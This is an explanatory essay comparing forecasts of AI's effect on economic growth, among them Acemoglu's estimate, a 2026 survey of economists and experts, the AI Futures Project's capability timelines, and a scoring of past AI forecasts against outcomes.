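Acemoglu's figure comes from a short calculation. One study estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the US economy, and another suggested that using it would be profitable for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. On those tasks, AI saves 27% of labour costs, and labour makes up about 57% of total costs. Multiplying these together (0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57) gives a productivity gain of about 0.71% over the decade. Acemoglu thinks the gain will probably be below 0.53%, because the early studies measured AI on tasks that are easy to learn.

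More capable AI would raise this estimate, but not close to 30% a year. If AI took on half of all tasks and halved their labour costs, the same calculation would give a gain of about 14% over ten years, or 1.3% a year. The method counts a single saving on each task and leaves out the feedback loops in which higher output pays for more AI workers and AI speeds up research.

The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh include the first of these loops in a model where tasks differ in how much computation they require, and AI takes on harder ones as computing power grows. The tasks left to people hold back output, as in other weak-link models. If there is always a harder task, people remain necessary and growth stays close to normal. If there is a hardest task and AI reaches it in 20 years, growth rises to about 18% a year and wages fall by about 85%.

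Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, traces the gap between forecasts to three questions:

- Can AI learn tasks that have no clear measure of success, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers?
- Will regulation, liability and habit keep firms from using it?
- Can it automate research?

(Shenk describes Acemoglu's and Korinek's figures as 25-fold apart, but this compares a ten-year total with an annual rate. Per year, they are about 250-fold apart.)

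If AI is learning the harder tasks, pay gaps between occupations such as copywriting and nursing should narrow faster than retraining could explain. If it is automating research, discoveries should start to increase with spending on computing rather than with the number of researchers. In May 2026 Shenk found neither change and judged that the evidence so far favoured the sceptics, but noted that the optimists' claims were mostly about later years.

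Forecasters who expect extremely capable AI don't all expect fast growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes several scenarios. Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. Yudkowsky expects AI at least as powerful, but his main forecast is that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead".

### What economists expect from very capable AI

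The most detailed survey of growth forecasts is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). It covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with an excellent record of prediction, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours on average.

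Everyone forecast the US economy first without assuming any scenario, and then under three scenarios of what AI could do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of all one-day freelance programming jobs. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost any five-day programming job, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can do years of research in months or days. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person.

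On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth.

| Group | 2025–29, as expected | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, as expected | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
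| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

No group's median forecast comes close to explosive growth, even assuming rapid progress. The economists' 3.5% is below the US average of about 4% from 1951 to 1973, though the population was growing faster then. Their 2.5% is still higher than most official and private forecasts, which are close to 2%.

The economists' most common reason for expecting so little was that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Several pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Those with the highest forecasts mostly expected AI to make major scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

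Karger and colleagues found that forecasters disagree mostly about the economics and much less about how capable AI will become, the opposite of what Cunningham had argued in 2025. According to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), disagreement about capabilities accounts for only 5.2% of the variation in forecasts. This may be because assuming the rapid scenario raises the economists' median growth forecast for the late 2040s by only one percentage point, while a typical economist's 80% range within that scenario runs from 1% to 7%.

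However, the scenarios specify AI's abilities only in 2030. If one economist expects progress to stop there and another expects superintelligence by 2035, the study would count their disagreement as one about economic effects. Its pooled results also treat all growth above 10% as 10%, so a forecast of 12% looks the same as one of 30%. Cunningham could therefore still be right about the most extreme forecasts.

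The sample is also small. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 completed the survey, and only two economists in the final sample came from the survey's group of especially well-known economists. Adjusting the economists' results for experience and location made little difference, but Karger and colleagues could not adjust for interest in AI.

The survey closed before the advances of autumn 2026. Those advances might make economists think the rapid scenario more likely, but their median forecast for growth under that scenario was only 3.5%. To expect explosive growth, these economists would have to change their minds about how capable AI affects an economy.

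### The capability forecasts of autumn 2026

The most striking recent forecasts are about AI's capabilities rather than growth. The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to surpass people, though their median dates were somewhat later. The group then moved to later dates, but in spring 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes in August.

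The change in November was much larger. In the new update, Lifland and colleagues all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo had expected it soonest, and he gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

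Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they take to mean that AI is making progress there 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They mostly concluded that the model was wrong, rather than that METR's estimate is too high, and added several simpler calculations. The earliest date, early 2027, comes from keeping only the model's runs that match METR's estimate. The latest, mid-2028, comes from extending the trend in how much faster staff say AI makes them.

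Most of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. If much of Anthropic's acceleration came from a one-time gain, such as training models to reason at length, several of the forecast dates would shift later.

Three days later, Dwarkesh Patel published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), an essay explaining a change of mind over the previous three months. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

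Patel relies partly on figures from the companies. Among the 10% of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most, daily use of coding agents rose over the summer of 2026 from about $1,000 per person to more than $7,000. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures measure how much the companies use AI rather than how much it helps them.

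Patel argues mainly by analogy with mathematics, where AI quickly went from failing school competitions to solving famous problems. Mathematicians often care more about new concepts than about any one answer, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a method works. Patel thinks AI is well suited to that goal because it is persistent and can combine known ideas. But a new training method is much harder to check than a formal proof.

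In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar jobs. Patel has long argued that models lack basic learning abilities that jobs require.

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. Patel reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and that his median date for full automation is 2040. People who build a model do not always share its forecast. Erdil helped build GATE, but according to Cunningham, he has said that he does not personally predict 30% average growth in the United States over the next ten years.

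Some of these disagreements will soon be easier to judge. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's predictions for that year are AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### How the forecasts have done

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table gives some of the results.

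| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI researchers in December 2024: AI solves a problem as famous as the Millennium Prize problems | about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Most forecasters: length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
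| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*: annualised revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 | about $65 billion |
| Most forecasters: effects on GDP and employment | nothing large yet | nothing large yet |

Todd chose which forecasts to include, and many of them concern mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest. A list with more forecasts about robots or self-driving cars might have given different results. The misses were also not fully independent, because forecasters shared a mistake. In early 2025, they could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd and others often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

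AI researchers' forecasts have changed considerably from one survey to the next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that, between two surveys a year apart, their median date for AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved 13 years closer, to 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The long gap between the two dates probably has more to do with the wording of the questions than with the time needed for deployment, which is the paper's explanation, because the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Forecasts that depend so much on wording are a poor guide to when AI will transform the economy.

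### Does that record tell us anything about growth?

Forecasters have underestimated AI's capabilities, which is a good reason to distrust growth forecasts that assume AI will stay weak. Acemoglu's is the clearest example. It assumes AI will affect 4.6% of the economy's tasks, but generative AI probably does about 3% already, so the share could pass 4.6% well before the decade ends. Even if AI affected 10% of tasks, though, by Acemoglu's calculation it would add only about 0.15 percentage points a year to growth.

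Revenue is the closest of Todd's measures to an economic result. It shows that customers want AI more than forecasters expected, and it helps pay for the next models. But $100 billion in revenue is only about 0.3% of US output, even if every customer were American. Forecasters could therefore underestimate AI revenue several times over without a noticeable error in their forecasts of economic growth.

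AI became much more capable than most people expected, but economic growth did not surprise them. This is weak evidence that capability turns into growth more slowly than the fastest forecasts imply, as the economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's study believe. It is weak because the unexpected gains in capability are recent and firms have had little time to use the new models. It also doesn't rule out a later jump in growth once AI can do whole jobs.

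Some past growth forecasts have been too high. Jovanovic and Rousseau, for example, overestimated how much computers would raise growth. It would therefore be a mistake to raise every growth forecast just because capability forecasts were too low.

Few of the large growth forecasts can be scored yet. Aschenbrenner's forecast of 30% growth, for example, is for the end of the decade. Penn Wharton expects AI's contribution to growth to peak at only 0.2 percentage points, in 2032. Acemoglu's forecast of an extra 0.07 points a year may never be testable from national statistics, because the usual revisions to the figures are far larger.
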